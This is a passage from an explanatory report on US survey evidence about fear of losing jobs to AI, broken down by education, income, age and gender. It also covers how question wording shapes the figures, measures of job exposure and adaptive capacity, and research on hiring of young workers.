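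The 32% comes from 78 interviews and has a margin of error of about 12 points. The 12-point gap between this group and graduates is just short of statistical significance, but the 16-point gap between it and people with some college is significant. The Center Square's figures show a similar pattern, with the most concern among people with a high school education or less. Neither result is strong alone, but together they are a good reason to break down the Reuters figures into more than two education groups.

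Workers with a high school education or less were also the most worried about the other five problems in the 2023 survey, including losing benefits and having their jobs moved overseas. Part of their fear of technology may come from having less secure jobs in general.

### Income matters more than a degree

Worry about job loss varies more clearly with income than with education. In 2019, Gallup found that 34% of workers with household incomes under $40,000 worried about technology replacing their job, compared with 9% of those with $100,000 or more. In 2023, the figures were 36% for households under $50,000 and 17% for those at $100,000 or more. The income brackets changed, so the gaps aren't exactly comparable, but a large income gap remained after the gap between graduates and non-graduates had mostly closed.

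The type of work seemed to matter less, at least in 2019. White-collar and blue-collar workers were almost equally worried (16% and 18%), but hourly workers were about twice as likely to worry as salaried workers (21% and 10%).

Graduates earn more on average, and people who earn more tend to worry less, which makes the similarity between graduates and non-graduates more surprising. If the two groups are equally afraid overall, graduates may be more afraid than non-graduates with the same income. Testing this would require individual workers' answers, since the published tables show income and education only separately.

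Gallup found that between 2021 and 2023, worry rose more among younger workers than older ones, and more among those earning less than $100,000 than among those earning more. Nearly all of the increase was among graduates, so it probably came mostly from younger graduates earning less than $100,000.

### Age and gender

Whether other surveys find fear as even by age as Reuters did depends on whose jobs the question is about.

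*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 22 to June 28. In the survey, 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, while 5% expected more. Pew published these results by age but not by education.

Adults under 30 are now about as likely as middle-aged adults to expect fewer jobs. In 2024, 61% of adults under 30 expected this, compared with 66% of those aged 30 to 49 and 69% of those aged 50 to 64. In 2026, the three figures were 73%, 74% and 72%. Only people aged 65 and over were less pessimistic, at 63%. Young adults have also become more negative about AI generally. In a separate 2026 survey, Gallup found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier.

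When asked about their own jobs, younger workers are much more afraid than older ones. In Gallup's August 2026 survey, as reported by Sputnik, 34% of workers aged 18 to 44 worried about technology making their job obsolete, compared with 19% of those aged 45 and over. The 15-point gap is too large to be chance, even with about 500 workers, and Gallup also found more worry among younger workers in 2019 and 2023. Older workers may expect to retire before technology makes their jobs obsolete.

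Men and women differ less. In 2023, Gallup found that 22% of men and 23% of women feared for their own jobs, and Ipsos found that men and women were about equally likely to say AI would make things worse for workers. The Center Square, however, reported more concern among women.

### The surveys side by side

Fear looks most even when surveys ask about the economy and compare graduates with everyone else. People's fear for their own jobs is now close to even too, though Gallup's samples could miss a gap of several points. Fear is least even at the strongest level of concern and among people with a high school education or less, who seem more fearful in both the Center Square and Gallup figures. Hope clearly differs by education, with graduates more than twice as likely as people with a high school education or less to expect AI to improve their job.

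| Survey | Date | Who answered | Question | Result by education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | June 3–8, 2026 | 4,531 adults | How concerned are you that AI will put you or someone in your household out of work? | "Fairly evenly" spread |
| Ipsos for Groundwork | June 11–16, 2026 | 1,533 workers and jobseekers | Will AI in workplaces make the worker experience better or worse? | Consistent across education levels; 67% overall said worse |
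| Ipsos for Groundwork | June 11–16, 2026 | 1,309 workers | How will AI affect your own job? | Nearly half of graduates expected it to improve, compared with one in five with high school or less |
| The Center Square | June 1–4, 2026 | 2,585 registered voters | How concerned are you about AI replacing jobs? (exact wording unclear) | 40% of those with high school or less were very concerned, compared with 36% of all voters |
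| McClain and Park | June 22–28, 2026 | 3,488 adults | Will AI lead to more or fewer US jobs over the next 20 years? | Not published; 71% overall expected fewer |
| Gallup | August 3–24, 2026 | About 500 workers | Are you worried that your job will become obsolete because of technology? | Graduates and non-graduates 4 points apart, order uncertain |

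## How much depends on asking about the household?

Asking about the whole household makes fear of AI look much more common than asking workers about their own jobs does, but it probably doesn't hide a large difference between graduates and non-graduates. Quinnipiac University's poll *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked workers about their own jobs, and the two groups were equally likely to be concerned. The household wording could still hide a gap of a few points, because some couples include one graduate and one non-graduate and many adults don't work.

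### Fear falls as the question gets closer

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 75% of adults were concerned about AI eliminating jobs in some professions, and 53% were concerned about it putting someone in their household out of work. The same people answered both questions on the same scale, so the 22-point drop almost certainly comes from what the questions were about.

Ipsos published no question about the respondent's own job. Quinnipiac asked one in its March 19-23 telephone survey of 1,397 adults. It first asked everyone whether advances in AI were likely to decrease job opportunities, increase them or not make much of a difference. Seven in ten expected a decrease, 7% an increase and 18% little difference. Quinnipiac then asked the 800 respondents with jobs, "How concerned are you that artificial intelligence may make your job obsolete?" Only 30% were concerned (10% very and 20% somewhat),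 while 21% were not so concerned and 48% were not concerned at all.

The two questions are about different people's jobs, but they also differ in that the first is about what respondents expect and the second is about how they feel. Only workers answered the second question, but this matters less because 71% of white-collar workers and 73% of blue-collar workers also expected fewer jobs.

Both figures have risen since April 2025, when 56% of adults expected fewer jobs and 21% of workers were concerned about their own jobs (Quinnipiac University, 2026). In May 2023, 24% of workers had that concern, so the share fell slightly before rising to 30%.

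Results vary widely even among questions about people's own jobs. Gallup's latest figure, which Saad reports, is 27%, and only 6% of workers told Ipsos that AI would replace their job. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 41% of employed people were worried about losing their job or having their hours cut because of AI. Including shorter hours probably raised the figure, since an employer can cut someone's hours without eliminating the job.

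| Whose job | Survey | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs in some professions | Ipsos, June 2026 | All adults | 75% concerned |
| Job opportunities for people in general | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | All adults | 70% expected fewer |
| One's own or a household member's | Ipsos, June 2026 | All adults | 53% concerned |
| One's own job or hours | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | Workers | 41% worried |
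| One's own | Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Workers | 30% concerned |

Wording also matters when pollsters ask about AI in general. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that had recruited their respondents at random, and in all five, more people were negative than positive. When Pew offered a middle answer, 37% of people took it and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac offered no middle answer, and 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives.

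That consistency doesn't extend to people's own jobs. Most adults expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, while most workers are not concerned about losing their own. Both majorities could be right, because if AI eliminated one job in ten, there would be fewer jobs but nine in ten workers would still have theirs.

### Why other people's jobs seem less safe

Psychologists have long found that people think bad events are less likely to happen to them than to others. They call this comparative or unrealistic optimism. *Do unbiased people act more rationally?* gives heart disease, divorce and railway accidents as examples. It also describes a common explanation, that the belief reduces anxiety or helps people feel in control.

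Researchers have found the same pattern with AI. Poland Insight's *AI Won't Replace Me* describes a SWPS University survey in which Poles saw the least risk from AI for "you and your close ones", more for someone in their city, more again for a fellow citizen, and the most for a person elsewhere in the world. *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment* (Barrera Jimenez, Arroyo Barriguete and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 201 people about jobs in particular. It uses the term "invulnerability bias" for workers' belief that AI will affect other people's jobs more than their own.

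The cause may be egocentrism rather than wishful thinking. *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, a paper that looked for evidence of wishful thinking and found none, discusses this simpler explanation. When an event is rare, people correctly see that it probably won't happen to them, but they forget that it probably won't happen to the average person either. They then rate their own risk as below average, even if they have no wish to reassure themselves.

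Workers may also know more about their own job than about other people's, or be unsure what AI can do in it. The Phoenix Center, a think tank, looked at an older Pew survey in which about three in four employed adults expected AI to have a major impact on workers in general, but only about a third expected one on their own work. The center cautions against calling this gap optimism bias, since workers often have no firsthand basis for judging how AI would handle their tasks. For example, a plumber who has read about layoffs at software firms has good reason to answer the two questions differently.

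People also worry about some dangers that include them. Roser reports that a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That is far more than the share of workers concerned about their own jobs, even though human extinction would presumably end those jobs too. A question about concern measures how bad people think an outcome would be as well as how likely they think it is.

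The household question asks about people the respondent knows well. *Age Group Differences in Household Accident Risk Perceptions* summarizes a review in which Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd found that comparative optimism is weaker when people compare themselves with someone close. A worker who feels safe will therefore probably think their partner is fairly safe too. If so, the household question gets a higher figure mainly because it covers more jobs.

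Asking about the household also combines two kinds of loss. Losing your own job threatens your income and everything else you value in the work, while a partner's job loss threatens mostly the household's income. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the UK, the US, Denmark and India, and classified only 26% of workers as valuing their job mainly for pay and benefits, and the rest as valuing it mainly for its purpose, the people or the status. Jacobs found similar motives among white-collar and blue-collar workers, so combining the two losses is unlikely to create much of a difference by education.

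Quinnipiac's poll doesn't show less comparative optimism among graduates than among non-graduates. Among graduates, 73% expected fewer jobs and 30% of workers were concerned about their own, a gap of 43 points. Among non-graduates, the gap was 38 points, from 68% to 30%. Education made no significant difference in the Polish survey either. There was some reason to expect a smaller gap among graduates, because *Invulnerability bias in perceptions of artificial intelligence's future impact on employment* reports less comparative optimism among people who know more about AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% of graduates said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, compared with 39% of non-graduates.

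### Own-job fear by education

A single Quinnipiac poll of workers found both parts of the Reuters/Ipsos pattern. Half of graduates were using AI to help them do their work, compared with 22% of non-graduates, but 30% of each group was concerned that AI may make their job obsolete.

Although the totals were equal, graduates and non-graduates differed in how strongly they felt. Non-graduates were more likely to be very concerned (12% to 7%) but also more likely to be not concerned at all (53% to 41%). Graduates more often chose one of the two middle answers. The difference in "not concerned at all" is larger than chance would easily produce, while the difference in "very concerned" is just short of that. The Center Square's poll also pointed to more strong concern among non-graduates, so combining "very" and "somewhat" probably does obscure a difference between the groups.

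The sample is too small to show that the groups are equal even on the combined measure. The margin of error for the 800 workers is 4.3 points. If about 40% of them were graduates, the true gap could be up to about 8 points in either direction.

### How mixed couples could hide a gap

A household question could make graduates and non-graduates look equally afraid when they aren't. The invented example below shows how this could happen and how large the effect could be.

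Suppose graduates and non-graduates are equal in number, and all live in couples where both partners work. Suppose also that 40% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates fear for their own jobs. One partner's fear is unrelated to the other's, and each person reports household job fear if either partner is afraid.

A couple has no household fear only if neither partner is afraid. For two graduates, the chance of this is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the chance of household fear is 64%. The same calculation gives 58% for a couple with one graduate (1 − 0.6 × 0.7) and 51% for two non-graduates (1 − 0.7 × 0.7).

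If three quarters of couples match in education, three quarters of graduates live with another graduate and the rest with a non-graduate. The averages are:

graduates: 0.75 × 64 + 0.25 × 58 = 62.5

non-graduates: 0.75 × 51 + 0.25 × 58 = 52.75

The gap is still almost 10 points, though both figures are more than 20 points higher than own-job fear. The result changes with the share of couples who match:

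| Couples who match in education | Graduates | Non-graduates | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 51% | 13 points |
| Three quarters | 62.5% | 52.8% | 9.8 points |
| Half | 61% | 54.5% | 6.5 points |
| None | 58% | 58% | 0 points |

Asking about the household can widen a gap. If every couple has matching education, a graduate's answer covers two people who are each more fearful than average, and the gap grows from 10 points to 13. The gap shrinks only when enough households are mixed. With equal numbers in each group, half of couples would match if people chose partners at random. People tend to choose partners with a similar education, so the true share is probably higher, and the gap would shrink by less than the 3.5 points in that row.

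The least realistic assumption is that partners' fears are unconnected. Couples read some of the same news, live in the same local economy and talk to each other. If two graduates always felt the same way, their household fear would be 40% rather than 64%. Any such agreement reduces how far the household figure rises above the own-job figure.

Asking about the household can hide a gender gap because almost every couple is mixed by gender. In Quinnipiac's poll, 39% of working women were concerned about their own jobs, compared with 23% of working men. If the same rule applied to couples of one man and one woman who both worked, household fear would be 53% (1 − 0.61 × 0.77) for husbands and wives alike, and the 16-point gap would disappear. Reuters described household job fear as fairly even by gender, but the question would tend to produce that result whether or not women were more afraid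 for their own jobs. The same description for education is stronger evidence, because most couples are not mixed by education.

The match with the national 53% is a coincidence. Many adults live with only one worker or none, so if 30% fear for their own jobs, the household figure should be well below 53%. Even if every adult lived in a two-worker household and partners' fears were unconnected, it would be only 51%. Some of the difference may come from wording, since AI could put people out of work without making their jobs obsolete. People may also admit more worry online than to a phone interviewer. Or some respondents may have been expressing a general dislike of AI rather than considering who in the household has a job and how safe it is.

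Household size could matter as well. If 30% of all workers fear for their own job, a worker who lives alone has a 30% chance of reporting fear for a job in the household, compared with 51% for one with a working partner. If graduates were 10 points more likely to have a working partner, that alone would make them about 2 points more likely to report this fear.

### Adults without jobs

Reuters/Ipsos asked all adults the household question, including retired people, students and others without work. In Quinnipiac's poll, 68% of graduates were employed, compared with 60% of non-graduates. Fear could therefore differ between graduates and non-graduates who work, even if it is equal among all adults in the two groups.

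Including people without jobs in a survey can lower the share who are worried about losing work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked all adults about losing a job or hours and recorded "not working" as a separate answer. Its *Artificial Intelligence — Topline Report* (2026) shows that 29% of all adults were worried and 30% were not working. Excluding those who were not working raises the worried share to the 41% reported for workers.

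The effect is much larger between age groups. Among people aged 30 to 49, 44% were worried, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. But 73% of the older group were not working, compared with 8% of the younger group. Among people with jobs, about 48% of the younger group and 30% of the older group were worried, so about half of the 36-point gap came from including people without jobs. The figure for older workers is rough because it is based on only about 80 people.

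Education should have a much smaller effect, since employment differs by only 8 points between graduates and non-graduates. In another invented example, suppose household job fear is 53% in both groups, and 40% of the people without jobs in each group are afraid for someone they live with. Fear among workers would then have to be about 59% for graduates and 62% for non-graduates, so the household figure would hide a gap of less than 3 points.

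If nobody without a job were afraid, 78% of working graduates and 88% of working non-graduates would be, a gap of 10 points. That is unrealistic, because a retired man can worry about his wife's job, and someone looking for work may think AI is the reason they can't find any. In the June survey for the Groundwork Collaborative, Ipsos found that unemployed people were more likely than those with jobs to feel that AI was already having a negative impact on their line of work. If the unemployed are especially afraid, including them would raise the figure for whichever group has more of them.

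### What data would settle it

The quickest check would be for Ipsos or Reuters to publish fear of job loss in the household by education for employed people only. If workers made up the same share of the June sample as of Quinnipiac's, there were roughly 2,850 of them. That is enough to detect a gap of about 4 points, half the smallest gap Quinnipiac's poll could detect. Publishing the "very concerned" share separately would show whether non-graduates also feel more strongly about job loss in the household.

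To measure the effect of the wording, a pollster would have to ask the same people separate questions about their own job and about other household members' jobs, with the same answer choices. The pollster would also need to know how many people in the household work and whether the respondent's partner has a degree. Interviewing both partners would be better still, because it would show how often they share the same fears and whether each knows what the other is worried about.

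Ipsos may already have part of this. Its topline lists another item from the same set of questions about concern as "held for future release", without giving the wording. That item could be about the respondent's own job or about something else.

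## Do graduates and non-graduates face the same risk?

Graduates and non-graduates could reasonably be equally afraid of losing their jobs, even if AI threatens them in different ways. Graduates are about twice as likely to work in the occupations most exposed to AI, but they tend to have more savings and more options if they lose a job. It's hard to tell whether these balance out, because high exposure doesn't always lead to job losses. So far, the biggest changes have been among young workers, particularly in office and customer service jobs, and researchers disagree about how much AI has contributed.

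### How researchers measure exposure

An occupation's exposure is how much of its work AI can do or speed up. To measure it, researchers usually take the occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US government database, score each task for what AI can do, and average the scores.

Eloundou and colleagues published the best-known scores of this kind in 2023. According to the AI company Anthropic, they gave a task a score of 1 if a language model alone could make it at least twice as fast, 0.5 if the model would need additional software to do so, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with four equally important tasks scored 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 would have an exposure of 0.625.

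Those scores reflect what language models could do in early 2023. For a newer measure, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, which they revised in November 2026, split 19,281 tasks into about 99,000 smaller ones. A tax preparer's task of preparing returns, for example, includes gathering documents, computing taxable income and authorizing the return, and AI is better at some of these than others. Three language models then estimated, for each task:

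- *A*, the percentage of the time that AI could save
- *B*, the percentage of the task that AI could complete to a professional standard without a person
- *C*, the percentage on which people keep an advantage, because it needs physical presence, trust, legal authority or expert judgment

The task's exposure is the average of the three, with *C* reversed:

exposure = (*A* + *B* + (100 − *C*)) ÷ 3

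A task with values of 60, 40 and 30 would score 57. Dominski and colleagues calculated scores for four stages of AI. The average occupation scored 12 before generative AI, 27 with the first chatbots, 36 with models that reason through problems, and 45 with agents that can carry out longer pieces of work. From the first stage to the last, exposure rose by 65 points for computer programmers and 9 points for dishwashers.

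Other measures use records of what people do with AI. Massenkoff and McCrory at Anthropic count a task only if AI could speed it up and people use the company's chatbot, Claude, for it at work often enough. Tasks that Claude fully automates count in full, and tasks where it assists a person count half. On this measure, AI covers 33% of the tasks in computing and mathematical occupations, although the 2023 scores suggest it could help with 94%. About 30% of workers, including cooks and bartenders, have jobs with no measured coverage. The measure excludes use of other companies' chatbots.

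A high score doesn't mean a job will disappear. If AI halves the time an accountant needs for each client, the firm could take on twice as many clients or employ half as many accountants. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review of these measures, also points out that they don't account for which tasks workers want to automate. It argues that they will therefore overestimate displacement in fields where workers control how AI is used.

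### Exposure by education

Graduates are more exposed than non-graduates on both kinds of measure. Dominski and colleagues ranked occupations by how much their exposure had risen since before generative AI. This increase predicts AI use at work better than the current level of exposure does. Graduates made up 63% of workers in the quarter of occupations with the largest increases and 11% in the quarter with the smallest.

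Those figures give a rough idea of each group's chance of having a highly exposed job. Graduates were 47% of employed people aged 25 and over in October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so they are probably around 45% of all workers. If each quarter of occupations contains a quarter of workers, then:

graduates in the top quarter: 0.63 × 0.25 ÷ 0.45 = 35%

non-graduates in the top quarter: 0.37 × 0.25 ÷ 0.55 = 17%

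The difference is much larger in the least exposed quarter, which by the same calculation includes about 6% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates.

Observed use shows a similar pattern. Anthropic found that people with graduate degrees made up 17.4% of workers in the most exposed quarter, compared with 4.5% of those in jobs with no coverage. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) combined Anthropic's data with the education that 670 occupations require. Average exposure was 12–13% for occupations that need at least a bachelor's degree and below 1% for those that need little preparation. These averages count each occupation equally, regardless of its size.

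The pattern also appears in Britain. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranked 5,784 workers by how exposed their jobs are to AI. Graduates ranked 25 percentile points higher than people whose highest qualification was from secondary school, and people with less than that were another 12 points lower.

But many non-graduates also have highly exposed jobs. In the US study by Dominski and colleagues, they make up 37% of workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations. Office and administrative support jobs alone account for 11% of all workers, and the exposure of these jobs has risen about as much as that of business, legal and engineering jobs.

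### Who could recover from losing a job

Exposure says nothing about how well a worker would cope with losing their job, which is what adaptive capacity is meant to measure. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations covering 96% of the US workforce on four things:

- **Savings:** the typical worker's wealth, leaving out homes, vehicles and businesses and subtracting unsecured debt
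- **Transferable skills:** how closely the job's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones
- **Location:** how dense the local job markets are where the occupation's workers live
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score because older people tend to have more trouble finding new work

The adaptive capacity score ranks occupations by the average of the four measures, which are put on a common scale and weighted equally. A score of 14 means that 14% of US workers are in occupations with lower adaptive capacity.

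Workers in occupations more exposed to AI tend to have higher adaptive capacity (a correlation of 0.5). Much of this is due to savings, which have the strongest link to exposure of the four components of adaptive capacity. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of occupations, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2% of the workforce, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity.

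| Occupation | Workers | Exposure | Adaptive capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 2.5 million | 50% | 22 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 1.7 million | 59% | 14 |
| Medical secretaries | 831,000 | 62% | 23 |
| Insurance sales agents | 469,000 | 53% | 24 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 646,000 | 56% | 99 |
| Marketing managers | 385,000 | 60% | 100 |
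| Financial and investment analysts | 341,000 | 50% | 99 |

The 6.1 million work in ten occupations, and the first three in the table account for about 5 million of them. A marketing manager and a secretary have almost the same exposure but rank near opposite ends for adaptive capacity.

Manning and Aguirre don't report adaptive capacity by education, so applying their results to graduates and non-graduates involves some guesswork. Managers and professionals mostly have degrees and score well on average, while clerical workers, many of whom don't have degrees, score poorly. But some highly exposed graduate jobs, including accountant and computer programmer, have middling scores because the skills are more specialized or the workers are older. The scores are averages for whole occupations, so a secretary with large savings gets the same score as one in debt.

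### Likelier for graduates, costlier for non-graduates?

These findings suggest why equal fear could be reasonable. Graduates are more likely to have jobs exposed to AI, and exposed jobs are more likely to disappear. Non-graduates are less likely to lose their jobs to AI but would suffer more if they did. If people's worry reflects both the chance of losing a job and how much the loss would hurt, the two groups could be equally worried.

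Suppose graduates have a 6% chance of losing their job to AI and non-graduates have a 3% chance, but a job loss does twice as much harm to a non-graduate. The expected harm is then the same for both.

There is strong evidence that graduates have more exposed jobs, but it's much less clear that exposed jobs are more likely to disappear. Anthropic compared its measure with the government's employment projections for 2024 to 2034 and found that an extra 10 points of coverage was associated with projected growth only 0.6 points lower. The 2023 scores showed no such relationship.

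How people use AI in a job seems to matter more than how much of the job it could do. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, but didn't find a similar fall where people mostly use it to help them with their work. A graduate's job could therefore be safer than a clerk's, even if AI could do much of both.

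Studies also disagree about whether non-graduates suffer more from a job loss. Manning and Aguirre cite a 2018 study by Braga, in which wages after a job loss fell by 20% for people with a bachelor's degree and 3% for those who had not finished high school. Graduates may lose more because their old employer had trained them in skills that other firms don't need. But Manning and Aguirre also cite a 2024 study by Athey and colleagues, using Swedish data, in which people with more education had smaller losses.

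A larger pay cut doesn't necessarily cause more hardship. A graduate whose salary falls by 20%, from $90,000 to $72,000, loses far more money than someone whose pay falls by 3%, from $35,000 to $33,950. But if both spend four months looking for work, the one without savings may be unable to pay the rent. Manning and Aguirre cite good evidence that savings help people through a period without pay, but much weaker evidence that having savings leads to a better-paid job afterward.

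Even if every premise were true, the two differences would affect fear in opposite directions, and graduates and non-graduates would be equally afraid only if those effects happened to be about the same size. Nobody has measured either difference well enough to check. The adaptive capacity scores are rankings, so they can't show whether losing a job is twice as bad for a secretary as for a marketing manager or only slightly worse.

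The argument also treats non-graduates as one group. An office clerk has high exposure and low adaptive capacity, while a cook has little exposure. If fear followed risk, clerks would be much more afraid than cooks. The Quinnipiac poll may reflect this split, since non-graduates chose both of the extreme answers about their own jobs more often than graduates did. Results by occupation would be needed to tell whether clerks were the worried ones.

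### Unemployment by education

Graduates are still less likely to be unemployed than non-graduates, but their advantage shrank in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes these rates for people aged 25 and over:

| Education | January 2025 | January 2026 | October 2026 (not seasonally adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than high school | 5.2% | 5.2% | 4.9% |
| High school | 4.4% | 4.5% | 3.6% |
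| Some college | 3.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 2.3% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

Unemployment among graduates rose by 0.6 percentage points over the year to January 2026, while the rates for the other groups barely changed. The rise is probably real rather than a chance error in one month's figure, because the graduate rate climbed fairly steadily through the year. The October figures aren't seasonally adjusted, so they don't show whether the rate has fallen since.

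The unemployment figures allow a comparison between groups in the same month. The three groups without a degree had a combined unemployment rate of 3.8%, about one and a half times the rate for graduates.

If AI were already putting large numbers of people out of work, it would show up in the US unemployment rate. Anthropic calculates that laying off everyone in the most exposed tenth of the workforce would raise that rate from 4% to 13%. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the rate in November was 4%. Employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, but one weak month is little evidence of AI's effect on jobs.

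### Young workers

Recent graduates are doing much worse than graduates as a whole. *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (Zahn, 2026) reports that 5.6% of them were unemployed, compared with 4.2% of all workers. Four years earlier, the two rates were nearly identical. Quartz (2026) reports that in the first quarter of 2026, 41.5% of recent graduates were in jobs that don't require a bachelor's degree, slightly below the 42.5% the New York Fed found in the previous quarter.

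The best-known evidence that AI is involved comes from Brynjolfsson and colleagues. They used payroll records from the company ADP to follow employment from before ChatGPT's release to June 2026. The records cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers each month. They divided occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, but they had 89:

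89 ÷ 110 = 0.81

That is the source of the study's headline figure, a 19% shortfall. The shortfall arose mostly because employers hired fewer young workers. Young workers in exposed jobs were no more likely than before to leave or be laid off.

Older workers showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses. Employment in their sample rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

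The study can't directly compare young graduates with young non-graduates, but it can compare occupations by the share of graduates they employ. Young workers' employment grew about 18 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for each occupation's share of graduates cut this gap to about 9 points. Part of the gap may therefore come from something other than AI that affects graduate jobs. But AI may also affect these jobs because they depend on the kind of knowledge people learn in college, in which case the adjustment removes some of AI's real effect.

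In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers had a degree, employment also fell in the jobs most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed. The gap extended to workers up to age 30, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that experience may protect non-graduates less than graduates.

Dominski and colleagues found that young non-graduates may even be the most affected. They used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2023. For every 12-point rise in an occupation's exposure, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% relative to occupations with similar workforces. The fall was about 9% for those without a degree and 3% for graduates, but the estimate for graduates is too imprecise to show whether the two groups differ.

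Computing jobs accounted for only 2% of the overall decline among young workers, although their exposure had risen the most. Office and administrative jobs accounted for 42%, including about a quarter from customer service representatives.

Unemployment shows the opposite pattern. For the same 12-point rise in exposure, unemployment rose by about half a point among graduates of all ages and didn't change among non-graduates. The survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so the increase reflects graduates who lost or left exposed jobs and excludes people who never had one. Graduates in exposed jobs seem to face a higher risk of becoming unemployed, while young non-graduates have more trouble getting those jobs.

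That only partly supports the idea that graduates are more likely than non-graduates to face disruption. The number of graduates aged 30 to 49 in exposed occupations grew, so some graduates benefited while others lost their jobs.

### Is AI the cause?

Some of the decline in hiring began too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that junior hiring started falling about six months before ChatGPT's release, and that remote work was a more likely cause. OPB also reports that the New York Fed found companies less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI didn't explain the rise in recent graduates' unemployment. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) makes a similar point about timing in its title.

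Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed jobs were losing ground before ChatGPT, after a boom during the pandemic. But by November 2022 these jobs were back to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to the least exposed jobs. A simple return to normal would have stopped there, whereas the decline among young workers continued for more than three years.

Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for it, the 18-point gap shrank only to about 15 points, but Dominski and colleagues found that adjusting for how common remote work was in each occupation could reduce the decline by up to half.

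Weak hiring across the economy may be hurting young people whether or not their jobs are exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found that young graduates were considerably more likely than young non-graduates to work in exposed occupations, but unemployment had risen for both groups over three years. Another post in the same series reports that hiring was low in all kinds of industries, and that the information sector, which has lost jobs recently, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. When few people leave their jobs and employers hire little, people looking for their first job suffer most.

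That doesn't rule out an effect from AI, which could be raising unemployment further in some occupations even if something else is raising it in both groups. Anthropic found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 started jobs in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 14% since 2022, though this was only just statistically significant. It found no clear rise in unemployment in those occupations.

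The size of the effect is also uncertain. From 2022 to 2024, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 percentage points in the ADP records but only 2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, where it could have been due to chance. ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, so the 19% figure may not apply to the whole country.

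AI has probably reduced hiring in at least some jobs, most likely including customer service. The evidence doesn't show that it has made either graduates or non-graduates as a whole much more likely to be out of work.

### Does fear follow the measured risk?

Graduates and non-graduates are about equally afraid of losing their jobs, even though their risks differ. Graduates are about twice as likely to have a job that is highly exposed to AI, while non-graduates are still more likely to be unemployed.

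Fear of job loss matches the evidence better by age than by education. In Gallup's August 2026 survey, workers under 45 were much more likely than older ones to worry that technology would make their jobs obsolete. Young workers are also the ones whose employment has fallen in occupations exposed to AI. But the fall mostly affects people in their early twenties, so it can't explain why a 40-year-old would worry.

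The gender gap in fear of losing one's own job also fits this pattern. Women were more worried than men in the Quinnipiac poll, and Anthropic found that the share of women was 16 percentage points higher among workers in the most exposed quarter than among those in jobs with no coverage. But Gallup found almost no difference between men and women in 2023.

Gallup and The Center Square both found more fear among people with low incomes than among people with high incomes. This counts against the argument that graduates and non-graduates are about equally afraid because graduates are more likely to face disruption but better able to cope with it. Income is the best test of that argument because people with high and low incomes differ in the same two ways. Workers in Anthropic's most exposed group earn 47% more than those with no exposure, and people with higher incomes usually have more savings.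 If the two differences canceled out, both income groups would be about equally afraid.

The argument could still be right if money protects people more than a degree does. Graduates' more exposed jobs would then offset the reassurance of their higher pay. To test this, researchers would need to compare graduates and non-graduates with similar incomes but different exposure.

Fear is also about future job losses, which employment data don't cover. A paralegal who has watched AI improve for three years could reasonably expect layoffs that haven't begun. Exposure scores come closer to measuring that risk, but they can't show whether or when employers will act on what AI can do.

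None of these studies shows who people had in mind when they answered the Reuters/Ipsos question. An accountant may have been thinking of a daughter who can't find her first job, and a cook of his wife, who answers phones for an insurance company. Asking for the occupation of the person they were worried about would let researchers compare the fear with that job's exposure to AI.

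## Does using AI make people more or less afraid for their jobs?

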